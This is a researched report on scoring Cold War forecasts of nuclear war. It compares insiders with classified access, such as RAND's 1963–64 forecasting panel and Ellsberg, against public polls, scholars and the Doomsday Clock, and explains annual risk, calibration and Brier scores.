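# Did Cold War insiders with classified access forecast nuclear catastrophe better than outsiders?

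## How to score forecasts of a war that did not happen

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, along with their allies, from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. Both countries built thousands of nuclear weapons and relied on deterrence, the threat of retaliation so destructive that the other side would gain nothing by striking first. Nobody knew whether deterrence would hold, and many people recorded how likely they thought it was to fail. Some of them knew government secrets about weapons, war plans and enemy forces. We can compare their expectations with those of people without such access, and with the outcome, which was no nuclear war. The comparison is useful today because people inside companies that develop artificial intelligence also forecast catastrophe from knowledge that outsiders lack.

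### Who counts as an insider

Governments on both sides classified information, restricting it by law to people they had approved. In the United States, approved people held a clearance, usually Secret or Top Secret, which they received after a background investigation. They could see only the information they needed for a particular job, and the most sensitive material, such as intercepted messages, had its own lists of permitted readers. A physicist who designed warheads might know a great deal about explosive yields and nothing about what American intelligence had learned from Moscow.

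Whether someone counts as an insider depends on the forecast. Insiders had authorised access to relevant classified information when they made the forecast, while outsiders forecast the same matter using only public information. American insiders included intelligence officers, presidents' advisers, weapons scientists and analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation established in 1948. RAND led much of the early American thinking about nuclear strategy, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

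Many people fall between insiders and outsiders. A retired official's classified knowledge may be out of date. A consultant may have read one classified study and none of the cables behind it. Groups can be mixed too. About half of the people who answered RAND's forecasting questionnaires in 1963–64 had no connection with RAND, and the workshops behind the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) included several former senior officials and officers. Counting such people as either insiders or outsiders would blur the comparison, so it is better to call them mixed cases.

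### Annual risk, calibration and the Brier score

A probability of nuclear war "makes no sense" without a period of time, as the engineer Hellman insists in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. The usual unit is annual risk, the chance of the event in one year. If that chance is p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one war in n years is

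1 − (1 − p)^n.

An annual risk of 1% comes to 22% over 25 years and 63.4% over a century. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, so one person's ten-year and 25-year forecasts may be inconsistent. These totals also assume a steady risk, but the risk varied during the Cold War. Hellman reckons that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He keeps the constant rate anyway because nobody can say when the next such month will come.

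Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequencies of events. Events given a 20% chance, for instance, should happen about one time in five. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, sorted 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. When the forecaster had said 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. The forecaster could learn from these results and adjust.

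The same paper introduced what is now called the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so his own scale ran from 0 to 2, while the version that Tetlock and colleagues use runs from 0 to 1. The score is useful because forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 30% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21. It would rise to 0.30 if she said 0% to sound decisive, and to 0.25 if she said 50% to be cautious.

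Both tools need many forecasts. The Weather Bureau got an outcome every few hours, whereas the Cold War supplied a single one.

### Three forecasts and one outcome

Imagine three people who each state the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years. The years pass without one.

| Forecast | Equivalent annual risk | Chance given to peace | Brier score after peace | Brier score had war come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
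| 1% | 0.04% | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 25% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| 95% | 11% | 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

The absence of war is strong evidence against the 95% forecast, but it barely separates the 1% and 25% forecasts. The strength of the evidence depends on the probability each forecaster gave to peace. The 1% forecaster gave it 0.99 and the 25% forecaster 0.75, so the evidence favors the 1% forecaster by only about 1.3 to 1, even though the 25% forecaster's Brier score is 625 times as large. The 95% forecaster gave peace a probability of 0.05, so the evidence favors the 25% forecaster over the 95% forecaster by 15 to 1. A reader who began with equal trust in all three should end with about 55% on the 1% forecaster, 42% on the 25% forecaster and 3% on the 95% forecaster.

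Over the 42 years from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 to 1991, the same annual risks would have given peace a 98%, 62% or under 1% chance. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against the forecast of near-certain war, but even 42 years of it favors the lowest-risk forecast over the middle one by only 1.6 to 1.

In 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 34 people how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists in the spread of nuclear weapons gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the rest gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better on their ten- and 25-year answers, with a Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the same answers as though a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, and the specialists did worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. When forecasts concern a single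 event, the ranking depends entirely on whether it happened, and lower forecasts always score better if it did not. Tetlock and colleagues write that the true annual risk in those years could have been 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use would have been about 28%.

Scoring can't usefully separate forecasters who all give an event a very low probability. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The Carnegie Endowment reports that their answers differed by a factor of about four million. Yet when nothing happened, all eight earned nearly perfect scores, because each had given that outcome a probability above 99.9%.

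Because there are so few outcomes to score, Hellman looks at near misses. He treats each year since 1955 as a coin toss, with tails meaning no war, and counts 66 tails in a row. A coin that teetered on its edge before landing tails suggests more risk than one that dropped flat. He uses the example of the Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accident until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had burst at ten or more times the rate of other airliners', and more than a tenth of the bursts had pierced a fuel tank. The crash followed the same sequence. By similar reasoning, Hellman puts the risk of deterrence failing at around 1% a year, close to the estimate of the 25% forecaster in the table.

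Counting near misses adds information, though less than the Concorde case suggests. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but someone has to judge how close each one came, and those judgments follow prior opinion. Among Tetlock's 34 forecasters, those who thought deterrence was fragile were much more likely to see several close calls in the Cold War (a correlation of 0.79 in absolute value). A count of near misses therefore partly repeats the view it is supposed to test. Much of the evidence also arrived late, as Scouras notes in *Framing the Questions*. One of the gravest incidents came to light only in 2002, and American insiders at the time knew no more about it than the public did.

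### Warnings, survivors and memory

A forecast of war might frighten leaders into preventing it, and the forecast would then look wrong because they acted on it. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, RAND's account of its panel, call this kind of forecast a self-defeating prophecy. Their example is an announcement that America is about to lose the race to the Moon, which might lead the country to redouble its effort.

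They also showed that a forecast that changes the risk it describes can still be accurate. Let f(x) be the probability of the event after a forecaster announces a probability of x. If higher announced figures lower the risk, f falls as x rises, and exactly one figure satisfies f(x) = x. For example, suppose war has a 40% chance if no one announces a forecast, and each ten points in the announced figure lower the risk by six points. A forecaster who announces 25% brings the risk to 25% and is right. Another who announces 40% brings it down to 16% and will look like an alarmist, although 40% was the correct figure without the warning.

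An insider's warning is probably more likely than an outsider's to prevent the event it forecasts, because it reaches the people who command the forces. The Carnegie Endowment relays the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence put a 50% chance on Vladimir Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled his troops in Kherson. The fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The troops withdrew across the river that November without being encircled, so the forecast can never be scored. But anyone who wrongly predicts a war can claim that the warning prevented it, and that claim deserves weight only where documents show that the warning changed a decision.

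Survivorship also complicates scoring, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who had put the chance of war at 95%. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record understates catastrophes that would remove their own observers. In its simplest model, a disaster has a 50% chance of occurring and, if it occurs, a 10% chance of leaving survivors. Only about 9% of the worlds that still have observers have the disaster in their past, so people who estimated the risk from their own history would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The paper lists nuclear war among the dangers to human existence, but it mainly analyzes asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that unobservable histories bias such estimates at all.

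Who is right makes little difference to scoring Cold War forecasts, because a nuclear war could be terrible and still leave people able to keep score. If the chance of that was only one half, the 25% forecaster's advantage over the 95% forecaster shrinks from 15:1 to 9:1 under the model of Ćirković and colleagues. All three forecasts tie only if a nuclear war was certain to leave nobody to keep score.

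Selective memory is probably a bigger problem. Newspapers and later books quote the famous scientist who says war will come within ten years, while an official who expects each year to pass quietly leaves nothing worth quoting. Suppose ten of 100 officials are alarmed, and a historian finds half of the alarmed remarks but only one in twenty of the calm ones. The historian will have five alarmed remarks and four or five calm ones, and officials will look evenly split. Opinions usually vary enough to provide a quotation for any thesis. When US Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts in 2005 for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, the 79 answers that Scouras reproduces ranged from 0 to 100%. Polls and panels in which everyone answers the same question are therefore better evidence than any number of striking remarks, even authentic ones.

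### What can be counted

Some Cold War forecasts avoid most of these problems. Intelligence agencies estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in a given year, and later evidence showed how many it had. Analysts predicted which countries would build a bomb, and each country either did or did not. Engineers could estimate how often weapons would be involved in accidents. Such forecasts can be checked against many outcomes, some bad and some not, so a forecaster who always predicts the worst will accumulate false positives, which are forecasts of things that do not happen.

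Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Each time, forecasters judged the chance that each of 21 candidate countries would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better, with an average score of 0.034 against 0.057 for other well-educated forecasters, a gap too large to put down to chance. They had no advantage in forecasting changes of national borders. The specialists were defined by their training and publications, whatever clearances they may have held, so the result measures the effect of expertise rather than access to classified information. The same method would work for insiders.

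A capability forecast concerns what a weapon, country or machine can do, or how many exist, while an intention forecast concerns what people or governments will decide to do. The question of war is mostly about intention. Missile counts are a matter of capability, and secret sources are good at them because a satellite can photograph a launch site. A photograph can't show whether a leader will order an attack in a crisis that has not begun, and the leader may not know either. Forecasting which countries will acquire nuclear weapons requires judging both capability and intention. Fewer countries have acquired them than President Kennedy and others predicted in the early 1960s, although many more have the technical ability, which suggests that the forecasters erred largely in judging what governments would choose. Accident counts record how often equipment and procedures failed, but not what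 a president or a submarine captain would have done next. An insider's good record on missile numbers is a reason to trust that person about missile numbers, but much weaker evidence that the same person could foresee a decision to use the missiles.

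## What the public, scholars and outside scientists expected

In spring 1945, a few months before Hiroshima, pollsters asked Americans whether they expected the country to get into another war within 25 years. Thirty-six percent said yes, TIME reported, and another 23% expected one within 50 years. The 36% were right, because American troops were fighting in Korea by 1950. But the question covered any war, and the Korean War did not become nuclear. Later polls asked about another world war, which is closer to this report's question. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that between 63% and 79% of Americans since 1946 had believed that any new major war would be nuclear. Few respondents can have held clearances, so the polls are a fair record of what outsiders expected.

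### World war within five years

Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup asked 21 times whether a world war was coming within five years. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) collects the results, and six of the polls show how much the answers changed.

| Poll | Yes | No | Don't know | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | 16% | 8% | Chinese and American troops fighting in Korea |
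| August 1959 | 19% | 56% | 25% | Soviet leader about to visit the United States |
| July 1960 | 47% | 39% | 15% | Soviet forces had shot down an American spy plane |
| September 1961 | 53% | 34% | 13% | Berlin Wall a month old |
| April 1963 | 24% | 58% | 18% | Six months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| June 1965 | 34% | 53% | 12% | American combat troops in Vietnam |

In 11 of the 21 polls, more people said yes than no, and no world war followed within five years of any of them. Eight of those 11 polls date from October 1950 to December 1954, and the other three from 1960 and 1961. Because the five-year periods within each group largely overlap, this poor record amounts to about two mistakes rather than eleven.

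Some of the movement in the polls may come from the wording. In April 1953 Gallup asked whether the United States "will find itself" in a world war, and 46% said yes for the next five years. In October it asked whether one was "likely", and 56% said yes, although the fighting in Korea had stopped between the two polls. The rise might be due to the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test that August, or to the new wording, since it is easier to call a war likely than to say it will happen.

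Poll answers followed the news, so they gave little warning of what came next. In mid-1961, 49% of Americans saw "much danger" of world war. By June 1962 the figure had dropped to 37%, and the missile crisis began four months later. No national poll measured opinion at the height of the crisis. By April 1963, only 5% expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure Smith found for the 1950s and 1960s.

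### Why a share of people is not a probability

When 76% of people tell a poll that they expect a war, the figure measures how many people think war is likely, not how likely they think it is. If everyone in a town put the chance of war at 45%, the poll would show 0% expecting one. If bad news then raised everyone's estimate to 55%, the poll would show 100%, although each person's estimate had risen by only ten points.

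The same poll result can therefore reflect very different average probabilities. If people say yes when they think war is more likely than not, and s is the share who do, the average can be anywhere from about 0.5s to 0.5 + 0.5s. It is lowest if those who say yes all put the chance barely above one half and everyone else puts it at zero, and highest if those who say yes are all certain of war and everyone else puts the chance just below one half. The range is 38% to 88% for March 1951 and about 10% to 60% for August 1959. Because these ranges overlap, even the largest swing in the Gallup series does not prove that the average estimate fell, though it very probably did.

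Some researchers asked people to estimate the probability of war. In 1954 the average person put the chance of another world war at about 50/50, according to Fiske. In the early 1980s, the average estimate of the chance of nuclear war within the respondent's lifetime was one third in Pittsburgh and one half in Chicago. If the average respondent had 40 years to live, those estimates imply annual risks of about 1% and 1.7%. The first is close to the estimate Hellman later made from near misses.

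Fiske concludes that Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed remarkably little in four decades, whereas Smith writes that nuclear anxiety often rose and fell sharply. Both could be right, because if many people's estimates of the chance of war are near one half, a bad month will push many of them above it while the average hardly moves. Fiske's numerical evidence is thin, since it comes from a few samples that answered different questions. But Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, a study for the American civil defense agency, found a similar pattern. The share of Americans who thought a nuclear attack likely or very likely rose from 28.7% in 1978 to 39.1% in 1987, yet his index of perceived likelihood stayed between 0.415 and 0.469 in six surveys over 24 years.

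### The fears of the 1980s

From 1977, Gallup's affiliates in many countries used a better question, which asked people to rate the chances of a world war within ten years from 0 (no chance) to 10 (absolute certainty). The published figure was usually the share who chose 5 or more. In the United States it was 37% in 1977, according to AMSR, an archive of market research. It reached 52% at the end of 1983, a year of unusually bad relations with Moscow, and fell to 29% by 1989, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993).

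Americans were more pessimistic than most of their allies. In the 1986 results listed in Slemrod's (1988) *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, 49% of Americans chose 5 or more, against 20% in Britain, 18% in West Germany and 14% in the Netherlands. West Germans lived where the two alliances' armies faced each other, and they could read much the same news as Americans. Slemrod warns that "world war" may not mean quite the same thing in every language. Still, such a large gap among people without classified access suggests that insiders' and outsiders' forecasts could also have differed for reasons other than what each group knew.

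In its 1984 General Social Survey, the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) asked people how likely "an all-out atomic war" was in the next ten years, on a scale from 1 (it won't happen) to 7 (it is certain), according to the survey's *landwar* entry. *Americans View The Military* (Davis and Sheatsley, 1985) reports that 7% called it certain and 22% chose 5 or more. But 41% chose 4 or more, so almost a fifth of the sample chose the midpoint, which may have meant even odds to some and "no idea" to others. Gallup's usual figure counts the midpoint as a high answer, while NORC's 22% leaves it out. The gap between Gallup's 52% and NORC's 22%, measured months apart, therefore mostly reflects different cut-off points rather than a collapse in fear.

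The 1984 survey is also useful because it asked about several possible futures, and some of them came true:

- Only 20% thought it likely that the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to reduce atomic arms, about as many as expected atomic war. The two governments signed such a treaty in 1987 and another in 1991.
- About half (49%) thought a conventional ground war involving thousands of troops likely, and the United States fought one against Iraq in 1991.
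- A majority (57%) thought it likely that the peace would hold but the arms buildup would continue. They were right about the peace.

People with more schooling were more likely to expect a buildup without atomic war. The share rose from 19% among those with eight years of school or less to 49% among those with 16 years. Younger adults were more pessimistic, with 25% of people in their twenties expecting atomic war, compared with 13% of those aged 60 or over. Veterans and people whose households depended on military money expected nuclear war about as often as everyone else. This suggests that familiarity with the armed forces was not enough to change a forecast, but it does not test the effect of classified information, because most of these people would have had no current access to it.

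### Did people believe their own answers?

People can tell a pollster they expect a world war without acting on that belief. If they do believe it, they might save less, since they have less of a future to save for. Slemrod looked for this pattern in 20 wealthy countries between 1981 and 1984. After he adjusted for income growth, age structure and pensions, countries where the share of people who gave world war at least an even chance was 10 percentage points higher had private saving rates about 4.1 percentage points lower. He gave large countries more weight in that estimate. When he weighted all countries equally, it fell by about half and he could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

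Evidence on individuals is somewhat better. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that people who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be saving, even after controls for economic, demographic and psychological differences. Fiske found that most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, but she doesn't infer that they were insincere. Most of them thought nothing they did would make a difference, and someone who believes that can expect a catastrophe and still live an ordinary life. The savings results make it hard to dismiss the poll answers as insincere, though they don't show whether a person who answered "5" would have bet at even odds.

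### Warnings without a number or a date

Many of the gloomiest scholars and campaigners never made a forecast that anyone could score. For example, *Science Technology and Death in the Nuclear Age* (Russell, 1991) describes the gloom of Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics and former State Department consultant, about humanity's "uncertain moral destiny" in the nuclear era. He was judging whether moral and political thought could keep up with science, and decades of peace do not refute that judgment.

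*The Present Danger*, an article in the magazine *Worldview*, comes closer to a forecast. It calls the likelihood of a global catastrophe "not small" and suggests it was a miracle that none had happened yet. The argument relies on public evidence, including a Brookings Institution study that counted 19 incidents involving American strategic nuclear forces between 1946 and 1973. But one reader could take "not small" to mean 5% and another 50%, over a year or over a century, so the phrase is compatible with almost any outcome short of permanent disarmament.

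Studies disagree about whether antinuclear activists in the 1980s thought nuclear war more probable than other people did. According to Fiske's review, they differed from others in how often they thought about it and in believing that citizens could prevent it. Survivalists, who stocked shelters and planned evacuations, tended to think nuclear war probable, impossible to prevent and possible to survive. Activists usually warned of war unless governments changed course. Because governments did so in the late 1980s, the absence of war afterward is weaker evidence against those warnings than against the forecasts of survivalists who expected war whatever anyone did.

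### Why Waltz and Mueller expected peace

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, made the best-known case for optimism in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that before 1945, governments could attack in the hope of a quick victory because a misjudgment might lose them only a province or an army. They often did misjudge, since the balance of forces was hard to estimate. Nuclear weapons made the decision much easier. A leader only has to ask whether some of the enemy's warheads might survive a first strike, because no gain is worth the cities that even a few would destroy. This kind of deterrence does not require equal arsenals or unusually wise leaders. Waltz therefore thought that war between nuclear powers was very unlikely, and that a slow spread of the weapons to more countries might make the world safer.

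John Mueller, a political scientist, expected peace for almost the opposite reason. In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), he argued that war between developed countries was dying out as duelling and slavery had, which people once accepted as normal and later came to find repellent. In his view, the First World War did the most to discredit war, and the Second would not have happened without Hitler. He concluded that nuclear weapons were not what kept the peace after 1945, because the victors were broadly content with what they had and the memory of the last war would have deterred them even without such weapons. He also argued that Soviet doctrine favored revolution and subversion over a direct attack on the West.

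In a world without nuclear weapons, Waltz would expect more great-power war and Mueller would not. We can't tell from the Cold War which of them is right, because the great powers had both nuclear weapons and bad memories of war throughout. Waltz published when fear was rising, and the next ten years matched his forecast. Mueller deserves less credit for forecasting, because his book appeared in the year the Berlin Wall fell and largely explained a peace he had already seen.

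Neither argument accounts well for a war that nobody chooses. Waltz assumes a leader who weighs the consequences, but a faulty warning system or a commander cut off from headquarters may start a war without that calculation. Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz for years, made this point in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces. If he is right, the peace was partly luck, since the Cold War would probably have passed without a nuclear war even at an annual risk of around 1%.

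The optimists reasonably answer that luck could not have lasted indefinitely. If each of the 60 incidents that Baum and colleagues collected had carried a 5% chance of war, the chance of getting through all 60 without war would have been under 5%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been about 55%. So the peace is evidence that the typical near miss did not come very close to war, but it is also consistent with a danger that most people would call unacceptable.

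### The Doomsday Clock

Outside scientists had their own measure of the danger, a clock set a few minutes before midnight that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has displayed since 1947. The magazine's founders were veterans of the American bomb project who had known wartime secrets, so the clock is not entirely an outsiders' measure, but its later settings were public judgments about events that anyone could follow. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1982) describes the setting as the editorial board's view of how great the danger of nuclear war was. The clock started at seven minutes to midnight, reached two in 1953 after the United States and the Soviet Union had both developed hydrogen bombs, and moved back to twelve by 1972.

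Converting those minutes into a probability requires an arbitrary assumption. Slemrod needed a measure of threat for his work on saving, so he subtracted the minutes from 17, a number he says he chose arbitrarily. Two minutes to midnight then gives 15 and twelve minutes gives 5, which makes war three times as likely at the worst setting as at the best. Subtracting from 13 would have made it eleven times as likely, and subtracting from 60 only 1.2 times. In 1991 the board moved the hands to 17 minutes, where his formula would have put the threat at zero.

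The clock also has no time horizon, so there is no date by which a setting can be judged right or wrong. The board moved it only ten times between 1947 and 1981, and Slemrod suspects that the board preferred rare, large moves because they attracted more attention. The hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight from before the missile crisis until the test ban treaty of 1963.

He assumed that the clock would follow public opinion fairly closely, but Gallup's polls contradict this for some years. The clock stayed at two minutes to midnight from late 1953 to the end of 1959, while the share of Americans who expected a world war within five years fell from 56% to 19% before rising again. In 1960 the board moved the hands back to seven minutes, though the share had reached 47% by that July. The board seems to have been judging the long-run state of the arms race and of diplomacy, while the public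 reacted to the latest crisis. Both are sensible to track, but neither is the same as the chance of war in a given period.

### How the extremes fared

Outsiders with the same public information ranged from people who thought a world war within five years more likely than not to scholars who thought war between nuclear powers close to impossible. The outcome is strong evidence against the first group's forecasts. If the chance of world war had been 60% in each five-year period from 1950 to 1990, the chance of avoiding one in all eight periods would have been about 1 in 1,500. Probably few people held that view for so long, since the polls show many of them calming down whenever a crisis passed, but they tended to overestimate the risk again in the next crisis.

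The optimists did best, but the long peace does little to show that they were better forecasters than people who gave war a moderate chance, such as the average respondent in Pittsburgh. Many Americans continued to expect a world war after the Cold War ended. In August 1989, 49% still expected another one, and most of those thought it would come within two decades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *49% of Americans Expect New War, Poll Says*. In 2025, 45% thought one likely within five to ten years, according to a YouGov poll described in Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear*.

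## RAND analysts: the 1963–64 forecasting panel and the refused pensions

Unlike Gallup's respondents and scholars such as Waltz, who had only public information, analysts at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, had access to secret documents when they studied the possibility of war. In 1963 and 1964 a RAND panel recorded moderate odds of a major war. More than 50 years later, Daniel Ellsberg recalled that as a young man at RAND he had not bothered with its pension plan because he doubted that anyone would prevent a catastrophe. The panel's odds and Ellsberg's story suggest that people with similar jobs had very different levels of fear.

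### What the analysts could see

RAND began in the planning rooms of the Second World War, where scientists helped commanders work out how to use radar, long-range rockets and other new weapons. The Air Force paid for most of its early work. Under the founders' terms, analysts would have ready access to decision-makers, choose most of their own subjects, and avoid defending Air Force doctrine (RAND, 1996).

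They still saw only part of what the government knew. For example, they needed a special code-word clearance to see satellite photographs of Soviet missile sites, as Thomas Powers explains in his review of Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* for The New York Review of Books. Analysts who lacked such a clearance often did not know it existed. In Truthdig's *Daniel Ellsberg*, Ellsberg says his RAND colleagues had no access to the satellite program.

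The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept even the name of their nuclear war plan from the secretary of defense. Ellsberg discovered the plan while working on a study of nuclear command in the Pacific in 1959 and 1960. The admiral in charge had let the researchers "talk to anyone, see anything," Ellsberg recalled in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*.

An ordinary RAND analyst in 1960 was an insider on some matters, such as how well American bombers would survive an attack on their bases, but might know little more than a well-read outsider about which cities the American war plan would destroy.

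### The war-prevention panel

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed for questioning experts without bringing them together. This gave persuasive speakers and eminent colleagues less chance to sway the rest. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war. Gordon and Helmer sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart. Between rounds, they showed members a summary of the group's answers and invited people with unusual views to explain them.

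Members of the war-prevention panel gave their personal odds of another major war twice, in June 1963 and January 1964. The published median was 10% for a war within 10 years. For a war within 25 years, Gordon and Helmer give a median of 25% in their summary but 20% in their closing comments. Since the 25-year estimates fell from the first round to the second, the higher figure may come from June and the lower one from January.

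The questionnaire described a major war as a confrontation between at least two of the great powers. That description did not require nuclear weapons, although Gordon and Helmer equated such a war with a third world war in describing the world of 1984. If three-quarters of such wars would have turned nuclear, a 25% chance of major war implies about a 19% chance of nuclear war. By any ordinary reading, no major war occurred. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, but the fighting did not spread.

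The panel also estimated how likely a major war was to start by each route, if one occurred. Multiplying these estimates by the 25% total chance of war gives the chance of war by each route within 25 years.

| Route to war | Share of the risk | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% | 11% |
| Escalation of a minor war already under way | 37% | 9% |
| Inadvertence, such as a nuclear accident | 11% | 3% |
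| Surprise attack with no crisis | 7% | 2% |

Surprise attack comes last, although preventing one was central to RAND's nuclear studies in the 1950s. The panel may have thought that better-protected American forces had removed the temptation to strike first, in which case the earlier worry had been useful, or that such an attack had never been likely. Ellsberg came to the second view. Mecklin (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues had been "countering an illusory threat."

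Over the seven months between the two rounds, the ten-year median stayed at 10%, but the middle half of the answers moved clearly downward. Among people who answered both times, nobody raised their ten-year figure, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original estimate. Gordon and Helmer suspected that recent events had made the panel more optimistic. In those months the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. One respondent had become more hopeful about an understanding with Moscow, and added, "Only for God's sake leave Germany divided!" Gallup's respondents also grew calmer after good news, so in this respect the panel behaved much like the public.

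Members then proposed 42 ways to make war less likely. They rated three kinds of measures highest: stronger Western conventional forces, better-protected command systems and retaliatory weapons, and new weapons on both sides that could survive an attack but could not be used for a surprise attack. They rated unilateral American steps toward disarmament lowest. Each member then estimated the risk again, assuming that governments vigorously pursued the measures they favored. The median estimate of the ten-year risk fell by 75%, but the typical member lowered their own estimate by only 25%.

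Both figures can be correct. Suppose three members' estimates start at 2%, 10% and 20% and end at 2%, 2.5% and 15%. The group's median falls by three-quarters, from 10% to 2.5%, but the individual reductions are 0%, 75% and 25%, with a median of 25%. The individual reductions are the better guide to what members thought policy could achieve. Over 25 years the typical reduction was a third, which would lower a 25% risk to about 17%.

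This affects scoring because the original odds assumed that present trends would continue. Governments adopted some of the favored measures, including better-protected retaliatory weapons, so a member who said 25% in 1963 could reasonably have said less by 1970 without admitting a mistake.

### A risk of about 1% a year

If the annual risk is steady, the panel's median forecasts of 10% over ten years and 25% over 25 years work out at 1.05% and 1.14% a year. They are nearly consistent, since a 10% chance over ten years implies a 23% chance over 25. Even the lower 25-year figure of 20% implies 0.9% a year. As a group, the panel seems to have avoided the common mistake of forgetting how fast a small risk builds up, though consistent medians don't prove that each member was consistent.

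The panel's median forecast was a 25% chance of war within 25 years, the same as the imaginary forecaster's. At that rate, peace had a 62% chance of lasting the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, so the fact that it lasted does little to show whether the panel forecast better or worse than someone who thought war almost impossible.

The result also does not show that the panel was well calibrated, because it made only two forecasts, and a war in 1970 would have counted against both. The outcome is good evidence only that the true risk was not several times higher than the panel thought. At 7% a year, the chance of 42 years without a major war would have been under 5%.

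The panel's estimate was close to some estimates by outsiders. Average answers in Pittsburgh and Chicago in the early 1980s implied annual risks of roughly 1% and 1.7%, and the panel's estimate falls between them. It is also near Hellman's 1%. These people answered different questions, up to several decades apart, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the panel's numbers are not evidence that working at RAND made people much more or less frightened of war than ordinary Americans.

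### Who answered

The panel was small and its membership kept changing. Its four questionnaires drew 18, 12, 13 and 17 replies, and 53% of the participants answered only once. The participation figures fit a group of 32 people, of whom 17 answered one questionnaire and six answered all four. Only the first and last questionnaires covered the odds of war, so the finding that nobody became gloomier depends on just six to 15 people who could have given odds both times.

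The panel also mixed insiders and outsiders. Of the 82 people in the whole study, 35 worked at RAND, seven were RAND consultants and 40 had no connection with it, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Only one of the 82 was a military officer. People could also volunteer answers to panels other than their own. The study came closer than almost any other of its time to asking insiders and outsiders the same question on the same day. But the published breakdown doesn't separate the war panel from the other five, or people with clearances from people without, so nobody can now compare the odds the two groups gave.

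Gordon and Helmer commented on secrecy in connection with the weapons panel. Members who knew military secrets couldn't speak freely, and the others lacked information about current work. They thought a classified version of the study would probably have produced more items and more reliable dates. They expressed no such regret about the war panel, though they wished they had added a panel on international relations, a subject on which much of the relevant evidence is public. Their remarks suggest that they expected secret information to help more with forecasts of capabilities, such as when a new weapon would be ready, than with forecasts of war.

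The other panels made forecasts that are easier to check, and several did badly. The combined forecast for 1984 included a permanent Moon base and completed crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The world population forecasts were 4.3 billion for 1984 and 5.1 billion for 2000, but the actual figures were about 4.8 and 6.1 billion. The automation panel's final median date for a machine that could understand an IQ test and score above 150 was 1990. These errors were mostly made by other people on other questions, so they don't count directly against the war panel, but they show that agreement reached by the Delphi method doesn't guarantee accuracy. When questions were repeated, the spread of opinion typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original width, whether or not the group was moving toward the right answer.

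### Ellsberg's pension

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and former Marine officer, consulted for RAND in the summer of 1958 and joined its staff in June 1959. He is best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers He Didn’t Get to Leak* (Rice, 2017) retells a story from his 2017 memoir of nuclear planning. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed they were working to save the world, but he was so doubtful of success that he didn't bother paying into RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. Rice tells this of Ellsberg alone, so it is poor evidence of what his colleagues expected.

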